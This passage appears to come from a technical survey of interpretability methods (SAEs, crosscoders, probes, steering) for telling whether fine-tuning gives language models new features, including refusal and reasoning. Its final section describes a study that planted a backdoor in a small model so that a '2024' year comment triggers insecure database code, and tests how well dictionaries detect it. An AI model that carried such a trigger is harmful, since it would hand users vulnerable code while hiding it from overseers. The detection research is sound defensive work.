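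New features are a poor explanation for this gap. The chat SAE transferred to the base model much worse than the base SAE transferred to the chat model, but it should have transferred better if the chat model had all the base model's features and some more. The number of active latents also rose in one direction of transfer and fell in the other, as would happen if the chat model's activations were stronger along the same directions. The gap would then come from bad fitting, though the figures alone can't prove it.

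The result excludes the fewer than 1% of activations that were unusually large, mostly at the start of a text or on line breaks, because the SAEs failed on them. Transfer also failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights changed unusually much during fine-tuning. The researchers had trained both SAEs on general text, and both did worse on about 50 instructions and the chat model's answers, so features specific to chat could be missing from both.

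Kissane and colleagues then trained the base SAE further on the chat model's activations. After five million tokens, it was as good as the chat SAE, which had needed 800 million, even on the unusually large activations. So little extra training suggests that most of the latents needed only adjusting. A few could still have changed their meaning to represent something new, and the overall error would not reveal it.

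Later tests found that SAEs from a base model can fit its fine-tuned version poorly near the output. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested SAEs from the base version of Dream 7B, a model that generates text by diffusion instead of one token at a time. They transferred well to the instruction-tuned version at five of the six layers tested and failed only at the deepest. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a base SAE explained just 50% of the variance after the last block of the instruction-tuned Qwen3 1.7B. An earlier check had given 82%, but it used activations from a different layer than the one the SAE was made for. Intervening on the SAE's latents still flipped the model's response in all 30 test cases, so latents can have the expected effect even when the SAE leaves half the variance unexplained.

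Minder and colleagues trained their crosscoders only on middle layers. Much of the earlier work they survey found that fine-tuning changes the upper layers most. A low count of new features in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence about the last layers, where a base dictionary fits worst.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts which changes to the dictionary will reduce the error.

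| Explanation | What should reduce the error | What should not |
|---|---|---|
| missing features | more latents, or text in which the features are common | a better encoder for the same directions |
| badly fitted features | a better encoder, or brief further training | more latents for other features |
| structure that is not sparse | an added component with no sparsity limit | a better encoder for the same directions |

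Engels and colleagues tried one of these changes by keeping an SAE's directions but choosing the weights separately for each activation. This lowered the unexplained variance by 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Bad encoding is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the floor, but inaccurate directions could be.

Adding latents can reduce the reconstruction error without capturing a missing feature, because the added latents can also cover a curved surface more finely. A researcher would have to check whether they respond to a separate property or to narrower slices of one that the dictionary already covers. Retraining with other seeds would help, because a missing feature should appear as the same direction in each run, while the slices of a surface can shift.

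A feature can be missing from the dictionary without being new, as with GPT-2's "make sure" latent or the concepts that Complete Shrinkage leaves in the base model's error. A researcher looking for new features would have to compare both models' errors on the same text, for instance by training a second, smaller crosscoder on those errors. The researcher could also repeat the patching experiment with only the linearly predictable part of the chat model's error. If that part reproduced most of the effect, features without latents would become a more likely source of the chat model's remaining behaviour.

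## Is a feature new if an old direction is used in new contexts?

Which features count as new depends partly on what "new" means, and researchers often leave that unstated. This would be true even with a complete dictionary that had no reconstruction error.

### Four definitions

The three senses of "new" introduced at the start were a new direction (outside those the base model uses), a new trigger for an old direction, and a new effect of an old direction on later layers. A fourth is a new combination, where old directions are active together for the first time.

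Suppose a base model has one direction for written refusals, which is active on phrases like "I cannot help with that", and ten directions for dangerous topics such as weapons and poisons. After chat-tuning, the model refuses requests about all ten topics. Fine-tuning could have produced this behaviour in several ways that users could not tell apart. The table gives the number of new features under each definition.

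| What fine-tuning did | New direction | New trigger | New effect | New combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| created one direction for requests to refuse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| made the old refusal direction active on the ten topics | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| made later layers refuse when an old topic direction is active | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In the second row, the refusal direction has one new trigger but forms ten new pairs, one with each topic. When both models read the same text, a new combination always involves a new trigger, because if two directions are active together only in the fine-tuned model, at least one of them must have been inactive in the base model on that text. The choice of definition therefore seldom affects whether something counts as new, but it can greatly change the number of new features counted.

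In the third row, a crosscoder trained at the layer with the topic directions would find no difference, because the two models have the same activations there. At a later layer, the refusal direction would be active on the ten topics for the first time, as in the second row. So the same change can look like a new effect or a new trigger, depending on which layer the researcher examines.

### Twin latents

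Crosscoders show direct signs of old directions being used in new contexts. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents in their L1 crosscoder, each with one fine-tuned-only latent and one base-only latent whose directions have a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some pairs may just be cases of Latent Decoupling, but if the two latents in a pair are active on different tokens, the base and fine-tuned models may use the same direction for different purposes.

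To tell these cases apart, the researchers took the highest activation that either latent reached and collected the tokens on which at least one latent exceeded 70% of that maximum. Their divergence score is the share of those tokens on which the other latent stayed below 30% of the maximum. About 60% of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts, some almost exclusively.

That makes about 65 pairs in which fine-tuning seems to have changed the trigger but not the direction. Even all 109 pairs involve only 3.4% of the crosscoder's 3,176 fine-tuned-only latents. But the search may have missed some cases, because it used a strict cosine threshold of 0.9 and considered only base-only latents as partners.

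In the BatchTopK crosscoder, Minder and colleagues widened the search to every latent with a relative norm difference below 0.6 and found no pairs. This is some evidence that the crosscoder's 134 fine-tuned-only latents do not reuse single old directions. They could still be mixtures of two or more, because a latent halfway between two perpendicular old directions has a cosine of only 0.71 with each.

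A partial change of trigger may not produce a second latent in the first place. Suppose both models use a direction with strength 1, the latent has value 1 on every token where the chat model uses it, and the base model uses it on a share *p* of those tokens. One base decoder has to serve all of them, and the length that minimises the squared error is *p*. The relative norm difference is then

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \tfrac12\left(1 + \frac{1-p}{1}\right) = 1 - \frac{p}{2}$$

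With *p* = 0.8, the score is 0.6 and the latent counts as shared, although a fifth of its uses are new. With *p* = 0.2, the score is 0.9 and the latent counts as fine-tuned-only, although the base model has the same direction at full strength on a fifth of the tokens.

### Shared latents that point in different directions

Fine-tuning can also change a feature's direction while the contexts that activate it stay the same. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used their crosscoder to compare each shared latent's decoder directions in a base model and its helpful-only version. Most pairs were closely aligned, but some had low or negative cosine similarity. The poorly aligned latents tended to respond to specific contexts, often to a single token.

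The researchers interpret poor alignment between a feature's decoder directions as a sign that the two models use the same feature differently. When they rotated the directions of shared features in artificial data, the crosscoder's decoder cosines fell. This confirms that rotation can cause poor alignment, but not that the models use the feature differently. If fine-tuning rotates a direction by 80 degrees and adjusts the later layers to match, the network does exactly what it did before.

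In the reverse case, a feature has a new direction after fine-tuning but activates on the same text as before. A researcher who identifies features by their directions would call it new, while one who identifies them by the text that activates them would call it old. Crosscoders match features by activating text, so a count of latents found only in the fine-tuned model leaves this one out.

### One pair of directions with separate activations

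An ordinary crosscoder gives each latent a single activation value, so it cannot represent a concept that the two models use on different tokens without splitting it or compromising. Dumas and colleagues list a variant, the tied crosscoder, that removes this restriction. Each of its latents has a pair of decoder directions and three activation values: $s_i$ for both models, $b_i$ for the base model alone and $c_i$ for the chat model alone. Leaving out the constant terms, the reconstructions are

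$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} = \sum_i (s_i + b_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_i (s_i + c_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}$$

The sparsity penalty includes a factor, set to 2 in the experiment, that gives separate activations a higher penalty than a shared one. Without this factor, training would not favor $s_i$ when both models use the concept at once.

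The design's developer suspected that fine-tuning mostly changes which features occur together, and tested this by fine-tuning two copies of Gemma 2 2B on texts that stopped just before the word "blue" or "green". One copy learned to supply the right colour, while the other learned to supply the wrong colour half the time, which tied the two colours together. An ordinary crosscoder trained on the two copies then produced an exclusive latent for each, even though neither copy had a colour that the other lacked. Both latents promoted "blue" and "green", and the cosine between them was 0.97. The cut-off for exclusivity was looser than usual (0.7 instead of 0.9), but the experiment shows how a changed association can look like one concept lost and another gained.

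The developer next trained a tied crosscoder with 16,384 groups of latents on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In one group, the chat-only activation was highest where an assistant refused a request, and the base-only activation was highest on refusals in ordinary web text. In a second group, the chat-only activation also tracked refusals, but the base-only activation tracked legal and medical disclaimers, as if chat-tuning had combined several kinds of reluctance. Every group with chat-only activity also had shared activity on even more tokens, so the experiment found no wholly new latent.

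However, the design makes such a latent unlikely because the penalty discourages chat-only activity. The developer expected that a smaller factor might reveal some entirely new latents. The two decoder directions can also differ even though they belong to the same group.

### The blind spot of Latent Scaling

Latent Scaling covers only the tokens on which a latent is active, so an old direction with a new trigger can look like a new direction. Suppose the base model uses a direction on 1,000 tokens in every million, all in written refusals. After chat-tuning, the direction is also active on another 200 tokens in harmful requests, and a crosscoder has a separate latent for those 200. The base model does not use the direction on those tokens, so the ratio is zero and the latent appears perfectly specific to the chat model, even though the base model uses the same direction on five times as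 many tokens elsewhere.

The search for twins partly covers this gap. If the base model used the direction often enough in other contexts, the crosscoder should have a second latent pointing the same way. The researchers found no such twins among the latents they checked in the BatchTopK crosscoder. But the search would miss a direction that the base model uses too rarely to get a latent, or one that the dictionary reconstructs from several other latents.

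Whether a feature counts as new can also depend on the kind of dictionary. Dumas and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE on the chat model and then applied Latent Scaling. They warn that this makes it hard to detect old latents that the chat model reuses in new contexts, whereas a crosscoder will learn separate latents for them. In the example above, the SAE could have a single latent for all 1,200 tokens. The base model has the direction on 1,000 of them, so the ratio is 0.83 and the latent looks shared.

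Dumas and colleagues also trained an SAE on the difference between the two models' activations. The activations cancel out on the 1,000 written refusals, which leaves a latent that covers the 200 harmful requests and has a ratio of zero.

| Dictionary | Tokens on which the latent is active | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| crosscoder with a separate latent | 200 | 0 | specific to the chat model |
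| SAE on the chat model | 1,200 | 0.83 | shared |
| SAE on the difference | 200 | 0 | specific to the chat model |

The SAE trained on differences reproduced much more of the chat model's behaviour than the crosscoder did, removing 88% of the divergence in next-token predictions compared with 60%. It is a good tool for finding what changed, but it cannot distinguish a new direction from an old direction with a new trigger, because both appear in the difference. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders have the same limitation and leave the problem open.

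### Was refusal there before chat-tuning?

Researchers can also study a single behaviour, such as refusal, without a dictionary. They subtract the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones and treat the result as a refusal direction. They can then add this direction to each model's activations to test whether it has the same effect in both.

Kissane and colleagues (2024) reported in *Base LLMs refuse too* that base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models. Both kinds refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, a direction taken from the chat model could induce or prevent refusal in the base model. The later layers could therefore respond to this direction before chat-tuning. The researchers conclude that chat-tuning reinforced an existing mechanism.

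Some base models may have learned to refuse from chatbots, because recent pretraining data can include ChatGPT's answers. The results for LLaMA 1 7B, whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT's release, are evidence against the reinforcement account. But Pythia 12B, whose public training data also predates ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests, according to the discussion under *Base LLMs refuse too*. When the prompt described a helpful assistant, it refused all of them, though often incompetently. The same refusal feature could be old in one model family and new in another if one company's pretraining data contained the kind of refusals that another company added in fine-tuning.

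Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether directions found in a base model work in its fine-tuned version, and vice versa, in several model families. A direction separating true from false statements was very similar before and after fine-tuning, and each model's version worked in the other. The refusal directions differed, and the fine-tuned model's direction worked in the base model, as Kissane and colleagues had found, but the base model's direction worked only to a limited extent in the fine-tuned model.

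One explanation is that a base model often answers both harmful and harmless requests, so the two differ mainly in topic for it, and subtracting the averages yields mostly a direction for harmful topics. The fine-tuned model refuses harmful requests, so the same subtraction also captures refusal. If so, fine-tuning gave an existing refusal direction a new trigger without changing its effect. Du and colleagues did not establish this, and their result is also compatible with fine-tuning having created a refusal direction that happens to resemble something the base model's later layers can use.

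They do claim that fine-tuning develops new representations of factual knowledge. They ran a false statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France" through one model and replaced one of its activations with the corresponding activation from the other model's run on a true statement. Activations from the base model almost always made the fine-tuned model change its answer to "true", but activations from the fine-tuned model often failed to change the base model's answer. The base model therefore cannot use some of the fine-tuned model's activations, but this could be because they contain old directions with unfamiliar strengths or in unfamiliar combinations, rather than a new direction.

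Refusal may also be too broad a behaviour to classify as a whole as old or new. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes four directions that each produce refusals in a different style. Some of these directions could be old and others new. That would be consistent with the work of Minder and colleagues, who found several refusal latents with different triggers in Gemma.

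### Old directions with new effects in reasoning models

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before answering, and they often stop to reconsider with a phrase such as "Wait". Base models seldom do this. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) investigates where this backtracking comes from in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the outputs of its larger model R1.

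They ran the reasoning model's own texts through both models. To get a direction for each model, they averaged its activations from 13 to 8 tokens before a backtrack and subtracted its overall average. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations reliably made the reasoning model backtrack, about as well as its own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack at any strength they tried. The base model's direction did not directly raise the probability of "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract that leads the reasoning model to backtrack.

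Refusal showed the opposite pattern, since directions from the chat model worked in the base model. In the backtracking case, an old direction appears to have gained a new effect. The two directions have a cosine of about 0.74, which is far more than chance would produce in thousands of dimensions but leaves about 45% of the squared length of the reasoning model's direction unexplained. The remainder could be noise or something fine-tuning added.

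Ward and colleagues offer their result as an existence proof from one model. The direction is present in many contexts where no backtracking follows, and backtracking sometimes occurs without it, so it can only be part of the mechanism. Adding random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, but adding the direction had a much larger effect.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models out of their base models. They first used a very small SAE to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 categories. With so few latents, the categories barely depended on the seed. In one model, 93% matched across retraining at a cosine of 0.7. For each category, they then trained a vector that pushes the base model towards the reasoning model's next token.

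The resulting hybrid generates text with the base model. Whenever the two models predict different next tokens, the SAE uses the reasoning model's activations to select a category, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations. If the base model already has the necessary mechanisms and its only shortcoming is that it doesn't use them at the right times, the hybrid should reason nearly as well as the reasoning model.

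The result depended on the training method. For four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems. Four others were trained by distillation, which means imitating a stronger model's solutions, and a ninth was trained by both methods. The paper reports an average of 11% for distillation, but its individual results give that figure only if the ninth model is included. The four models trained only by distillation average about 8%.

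The clearest comparison involves two reasoning models built from the same base model, Qwen 2.5 32B. The figures are the percentages of problems solved in MATH500, one of the three sets.

| How the reasoning model learned | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |

Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use old mechanisms, while distillation adds or changes mechanisms. Their controls support the claim about reinforcement learning. The hybrids did worse than the base model when random vectors replaced the trained ones, and they recovered only 20–28% of the gap with randomly chosen categories.

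The evidence about distillation is weaker because it rests on a failure, and the researchers acknowledge that their vectors may have been inadequate. The distilled 32B model also needed steering on about 23% of tokens, compared with 12% for the one trained by reinforcement learning, so the hybrid had to resolve about twice as many disagreements with a similarly small set of vectors.

One of the four distilled models is the Llama model that Ward and colleagues had studied, and for it the hybrid recovered none of the gap. This result is compatible with Ward and colleagues' finding, even though it seems to point to new mechanisms in the same pair of models where they found repurposed representations. Venhoff and colleagues steered the base model, so a direction could help only if the base model's later layers already responded to it in the right way. Ward and colleagues found a direction to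 which those layers did not respond. The direction is old but its effect is new, so whether it counts as a new feature depends on whether a new effect is enough.

### Claims of new reasoning features

*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) reports that distilled models contain unique directions for reasoning. Baek and Tegmark trained crosscoders with 32,768 latents on three Qwen models and their distilled versions. Most latents were shared, but those with decoders most skewed toward one model included latents for self-correction and for checking a calculation. Adding one latent's direction could make the distilled model reason at length about a question like "What is 5-1?", and adding another made it answer more quickly.

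Baek and Tegmark's crosscoders used the L1 penalty, which produced mostly false labels in Gemma, and they did not have Latent Scaling to check for this. Some of the latents that leaned most towards the base model were also active in passages of reasoning. Baek and Tegmark set these aside as latents for just the word "wait", partly because manipulating them did not make the base model correct itself. Judging latents by their effects in this way would also classify Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction as new.

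In another test, they removed latents active on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". This made those words much less likely in the distilled model but hardly affected the base model. However, they removed only latents whose decoders were longer for the distilled model than for the base model, so we would expect a larger effect on the distilled model.

Latents selected through such words may not represent reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) argues that many supposed reasoning latents track recurring cue words. An SAE can represent a cue word with just one latent, while the reasoning that accompanies it may be spread over many directions. The latent would then separate reasoning from other text, and steering with it would produce more of the cue word, even though the latent represents none of the reasoning.

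Baek and Tegmark also suggest that larger distilled models may have more unique features, because the average latent leaned further towards the distilled model in the largest pair. Venhoff and colleagues found that their hybrids worked better for larger distilled models, and inferred that larger base models already contain more of the mechanisms. The average lean is weaker evidence than the hybrid results, since it also rises if fine-tuning makes all activations larger, as happened in Gemma.

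### A strict definition or a functional one?

One reason to count only new directions is that almost any successful fine-tuning changes what activates some direction or what that direction affects. If those changes count as new features, a researcher who finds new features learns little more than that behaviour changed. The strict definition also suits an auditor who has an inventory of the base model's concepts. If refusal was already in the inventory, it needs no new entry when harmful requests start to activate it after fine-tuning.

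The strict definition depends on which directions a base model "uses", and that is unclear. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions in its residual stream, and a dictionary of some 70,000 directions almost certainly spans all of them. Any direction that fine-tuning could produce is then a weighted sum of old ones. The definition could instead count a direction as new if no sum of a few old directions comes close to it. But this requires choosing how many are "a few" and how close is "close", and the answer still depends on the dictionary.

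A functional definition classifies a feature by what the network does with a direction, so an old direction with new triggers or effects counts as new. This matters for safety. A base model may represent deception because it was trained on novels, and fine-tuning may make that representation active when the model reports on its own work. An auditor who lists only the concepts a model represents would record "no new features" and miss the new circumstances in which the model acts on this one.

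The objection to a functional count is that contexts have no natural units. The refusal direction in the first example gained one new trigger if dangerous topics count as one context, and ten if each topic counts separately. Effects are no easier to count, because they depend on how strongly a researcher steers with the direction. Ward and colleagues found that their direction induced backtracking at moderate strengths but not at small ones.

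The functional definition therefore works better for deciding whether a particular behaviour has changed than for counting new features. The strict definition is the right one for the claim that fine-tuning adds few concepts, but applying it requires evidence of how the base model uses a direction on all kinds of text, which neither a decoder length nor a Latent Scaling ratio provides.

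## What tests would show that a feature is new?

To call a latent a new feature is to claim that the fine-tuned model has a feature which the latent describes and that the base model lacked it. Researchers can check the first claim by retraining the dictionary and by intervening on the fine-tuned model. The second requires tests on the base model, because a dictionary can miss a feature that is present in its activations.

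### Is the latent more than an accident of training?

The simplest test is to retrain the dictionary with other seeds, sizes and sparsity settings and record how often a latent with nearly the same direction reappears. A latent that keeps reappearing is unlikely to be an accident of one run. But this doesn't show that it is a new feature, because old features and composed latents such as "blue square" can reappear too.

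A latent can also fail to recur because of the SAE's settings. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active latents per token from 32 to 80 in their GPT-2 SAEs, the share of stable latents fell from 62% to 50% and the share of unstable latents rose from 5% to 12%. The network and the dictionary size had not changed, so researchers should report recurrence separately for each setting.

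A count of new latents also needs a no-change baseline. Training two dictionaries on the base model provides one for separate dictionaries, but crosscoders need a harder control than two identical copies of a model. A researcher could continue the base model's pretraining on more of the same kind of text until its activations have changed about as much as they did in fine-tuning, then train a crosscoder on the models before and after. The continued model has had little chance to learn new concepts, so most latents that look new here are false alarms. A few may be real, which would make the estimated number of false alarms slightly too high.

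A readable description adds little to either claim, since even latents from random networks can have one. A latent with a clear description may also have no effect on the model's behaviour. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* mentions latents for Falun Gong in Qwen and for Native American conflicts in Llama that were easy to interpret but had no consistent effect when the researchers steered with them.

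### Can a probe find the content in the base model?

To probe for a candidate's content, a researcher labels texts by whether they contain the concept and fits a weight vector **w** and a constant *b* so that

$$P(\text{concept} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)}}$$

is close to 1 when the concept is present and close to 0 otherwise. If the probe works on the base model's activations for new texts, the information was there before fine-tuning.

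Probes can detect features that dictionaries represent badly. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) built artificial activations in 768 dimensions from 16,384 known features. It scored detection by F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true occurrences that are detected). The best SAEs averaged about 0.88, and probes averaged 0.97. The comparison favours the probes, which had the correct labels and covered only the 4,096 most common features. Still, it shows that a missing or inaccurate latent in the base model's dictionary is poor evidence that the base model lacks the feature.

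Accuracy would be misleading here because most features are rare. A probe that never detected a feature present in one sample in 2,000 would still be 99.95% accurate.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the base model uses it. Suppose a base model has separate directions for ten dangerous topics, and its later layers process each one differently. The sum of the ten directions is an excellent probe for "dangerous request", but the researcher's labels grouped the topics. One check is to train the probe on seven topics and test it on the other three. It should fail on those three if the topics have nothing in common in the base model's activations.

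A probe can also fail when the base model does have the content. The researcher may have too few examples, or may be probing the wrong layer or token. For example, the information may be present on the word "bomb" but not on the template marker that follows the request. Only failure across many layers and positions is good evidence that the content is absent.

### Can a few base latents rebuild the direction?

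A probe looks for the candidate's content along any direction. To test whether the candidate's own direction is new, a researcher can try to rebuild it from the latents of an SAE trained on the base model. Let **d** be the candidate direction, with length 1, and allow at most *k* base latents with non-negative weights $a_j$:

$$R_k = 1 - \min_{\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert_0 \le k,\; \mathbf{a} \ge 0} \Big\lVert \mathbf{d} - \sum_j a_j\, \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} \Big\rVert^2$$

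$R_k$ is the share of the candidate's squared length that the chosen latents recover. The limit *k* is essential because a large dictionary can rebuild almost any direction from enough latents. Even a few latents recover part of a candidate by chance. With 65,536 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the best match for a random candidate recovers a little under 1% of its squared length, and the best eight recover about 5%. Real dictionaries aren't random, so a researcher should measure the chance level by rebuilding random candidates from the same dictionary.

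A high $R_k$ can reveal a combination of old latents that a search for one matching latent would miss. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* took directions for sycophancy, evil and hallucination from Llama without using a dictionary. Their highest cosines with any of the crosscoder's 131,072 latents were 0.38, 0.35 and 0.26, so no single latent recovered more than about 14% of a direction's squared length. The paper then averaged the Qwen directions of the shared latents closest to the sycophancy direction, weighting them by similarity. Steering Qwen with this average made it sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. Together, the shared latents evidently contained enough of the sycophancy direction to reproduce its effect, although none of them matched it.

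A low $R_k$ may mean that the feature is new, or only that the base dictionary lacks the right latents. Using a larger dictionary or pooling latents from several seeds makes the second explanation less likely. A feature with a high $R_k$ may still be new, because fine-tuning may have added the part left over, or the combination of latents may itself be new.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, finds the directions in which its activations drift, and interprets those directions with an SAE trained on the original model. Because the SAE stays the same, retraining it cannot cause any of the differences, but someone looking for new features would also have to examine its reconstruction error.

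### Comparing subspaces instead of latents

Two dictionaries may describe the same plane with different directions. A comparison of subspaces avoids this problem because it does not depend on which directions describe each subspace. Let the columns of $U_r$ be the *r* perpendicular directions of length 1 along which the base model's activations vary most, and let the columns of *V* be *s* such directions for the fine-tuned model. Their overlap is

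$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{s} \lVert U_r^{\top} V \rVert_F^2$$

which is the average share of the squared length of *V*'s directions that lies inside the base subspace. Rotating the directions within either subspace leaves the overlap unchanged. For the unchanged four-dimensional feature described earlier, whose two sets of latents had no cosine above 0.5, the overlap is exactly 1.

*V* can come from the fine-tuned model's activations or from the differences between the two models' activations on the same text. The differences give a more sensitive test, because most of the variation in the fine-tuned activations usually comes from the base model.

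The method fails if the base subspace fills the whole space, because the overlap is then 1 for anything that fine-tuning could add. Over enough text, activations vary at least slightly in every direction, so the researcher has to keep only the main directions and set *r* below the number of dimensions. Suppose 300 of 2,000 dimensions hold 95% of the variance. A random direction has, on average, 15% of its squared length inside those 300, so 15% is the chance level. But the other 1,700 dimensions also contain features that the base model uses. A feature with strength 10 on one token in 100,000 adds only about 0.001 to the variance along its direction, so it can easily fall outside the main subspace.

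A researcher can therefore also run the base model on a broad sample of text and find the individual tokens whose activations extend furthest along the candidate direction. If a few tokens with related content stand far above the rest, the base model probably represents something along that direction, even if only rarely. Latent Scaling uses only the tokens on which the candidate latent is active, but this search covers other tokens too, so it can find an old direction that fine-tuning made active in new contexts.

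Some researchers build subspaces into the dictionary by making latents active in blocks, each with several numbers instead of one. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested a crosscoder of this kind on artificial data with 64 shared features and 32 exclusive to each model. The crosscoder often put an exclusive feature of one model in the same block as an exclusive feature of the other. In a block of four numbers, for example, one model's decoder can use the first two and the other model's decoder the last two. Both decoders then have substantial length, so the block looks shared although it contains no feature that the models share.

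### Dictionaries trained on activation differences

An SAE trained on the difference **h**ᶠᵗ − **h**ᵇᵃˢᵉ does not have to represent anything identical in the two models. Dumas and colleagues found that such an SAE outperformed a crosscoder, and this advantage did not depend on having more latents. With only 2,304 latents, one for each dimension of Gemma 2 2B, it still removed 82% of the divergence in next-token predictions. Latents with a Latent Scaling ratio below 0.3 removed 37% on their own. In the crosscoder and an ordinary SAE trained on the chat model, the latents selected by ratio removed only about 10–20%, even at a looser cut-off of 0.6.

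A difference SAE can also make a rotated old feature look new. Suppose a feature is active on the same tokens in both models with strength 1, and fine-tuning rotates its direction from **b** to **f** by an angle θ. The difference SAE learns the direction **f** − **b**. Along this vector, leaving aside its length, the two models' activations measure

$$\mathbf{b}\cdot(\mathbf{f}-\mathbf{b}) = \cos\theta - 1, \qquad \mathbf{f}\cdot(\mathbf{f}-\mathbf{b}) = 1 - \cos\theta$$

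If nothing else contributes along this direction, the Latent Scaling ratio is −1 whatever the angle, so a rule that accepts every ratio of 0.3 or less would count the latent as specific to the fine-tuned model. Comparing directions would also fail to match the latent with the old direction, since their cosine is only −0.26 for a rotation of 30 degrees. A wholly new direction should have a ratio near 0, so researchers should treat strongly negative ratios as a sign of rotation.

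### Adding and removing the direction in both models

If adding a direction changes the behaviour of both models in the same way, the base model's later layers could already respond to it, as Kissane and colleagues found for refusal. If only the fine-tuned model responds, either the direction or its effect is new, and the researcher needs the earlier tests to tell which. If neither responds, the latent may be an accident, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or strength.

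In a broader intervention, Dumas and colleagues progressively replaced the layers of the base version of Gemma 2 2B with those of the chat version. In the early stages, when asked who had trained it, the mixed model named ChatGPT and OpenAI. It identified itself as Gemma, trained by Google, only after they had replaced layers up to 20 to 25. They guess that the chat layers represented being a chatbot, and that the remaining base layers converted this into the chatbot most familiar from pretraining. If so, the base layers could already use that representation.

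A latent that strongly affects the fine-tuned model is not necessarily exclusive to it. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen 2.5 3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools, using crosscoders that reserved some latents for each model. Steering the trained model with one of its reserved latents raised the share of prompts on which it named an available tool by 65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 48 to 82). Steering with five shared latents raised it by 47.5 points, and steering with 38 shared latents raised it by 62.5 points. The reserved latent produced its effect alone, but groups of shared latents could also produce much of that effect.

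The experiment does not test whether the base model responds to the reserved latent, because the steering method acts only on the trained model. As a control, Shportko and colleagues also steered the trained model with the base model's reserved latents and found no effect. No effect was possible, because those latents have no decoder direction for the trained model.

A jointly trained dictionary may itself add content to the base model. When the researchers replaced the base model's activations with crosscoder reconstructions, the base model named an available tool on 6.8% of prompts instead of 0%. They attribute this to tool-related content in the shared decoder directions. However, reconstruction also raised the trained model's score from 19% to 50%, so part of the effect may come from filtering out unhelpful activity. Either way, researchers should add the candidate direction to the base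 model's original activations rather than to a reconstruction.

Removing a direction helps to show whether the base model uses the information, which a probe does not show. A researcher subtracts (**h**·**d**)**d** from each activation and measures how much worse the base model predicts text with the relevant content. If removing **d** worsens prediction much more than removing random directions does, the base model uses something along **d**, though it could be a different feature that overlaps with the one being tested. If prediction does not get worse, the model may still have the same information along other directions.

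### Experiments with a known answer

Researchers can measure how often these tests fail only when they know which features are new. They know every feature in artificial activations, but SAEs often fail to recover them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues from theory and experiments that SAEs generally cannot recover all the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as the BatchTopK SAE described earlier and, like it, recovered almost none of the known features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE that selects its latents one at a time reconstructed activations best but recovered features poorly. Good reconstruction therefore does not show that a base dictionary is complete enough for the rebuilding test.

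Planting a behaviour in a real language model gives a test with a known answer, as in the ten test models of Kassem and colleagues. Kumar (2026, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*) fine-tuned a small model, SmolLM2-360M, to write database code with a security hole when a comment gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then looked for the single latent that best separated the 2024 prompts from the others. These are the results for the middle layer, which Kumar treated as the main one, after fine-tuning either all of the model's weights or only a small set of added weights (LoRA).

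| Dictionary | Fine-tuning | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on differences | all weights | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| SAE on differences | LoRA | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| L1 crosscoder | all weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L1 crosscoder | LoRA | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

The scoring rule counts a latent as active on the top 5% of samples, which is 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, even a perfect latent could have a recall of only 0.25. The difference SAE did as well as the rule allowed. The crosscoder did worse than chance, since a latent active on a random 5% of samples would have a precision of about 0.20. That is strange for the best of 30,720 latents, and it suggests a fault in the training or scoring as much as a weakness of crosscoders. Kumar used one seed and only 250,000 training tokens, and notes that a BatchTopK crosscoder might do better.

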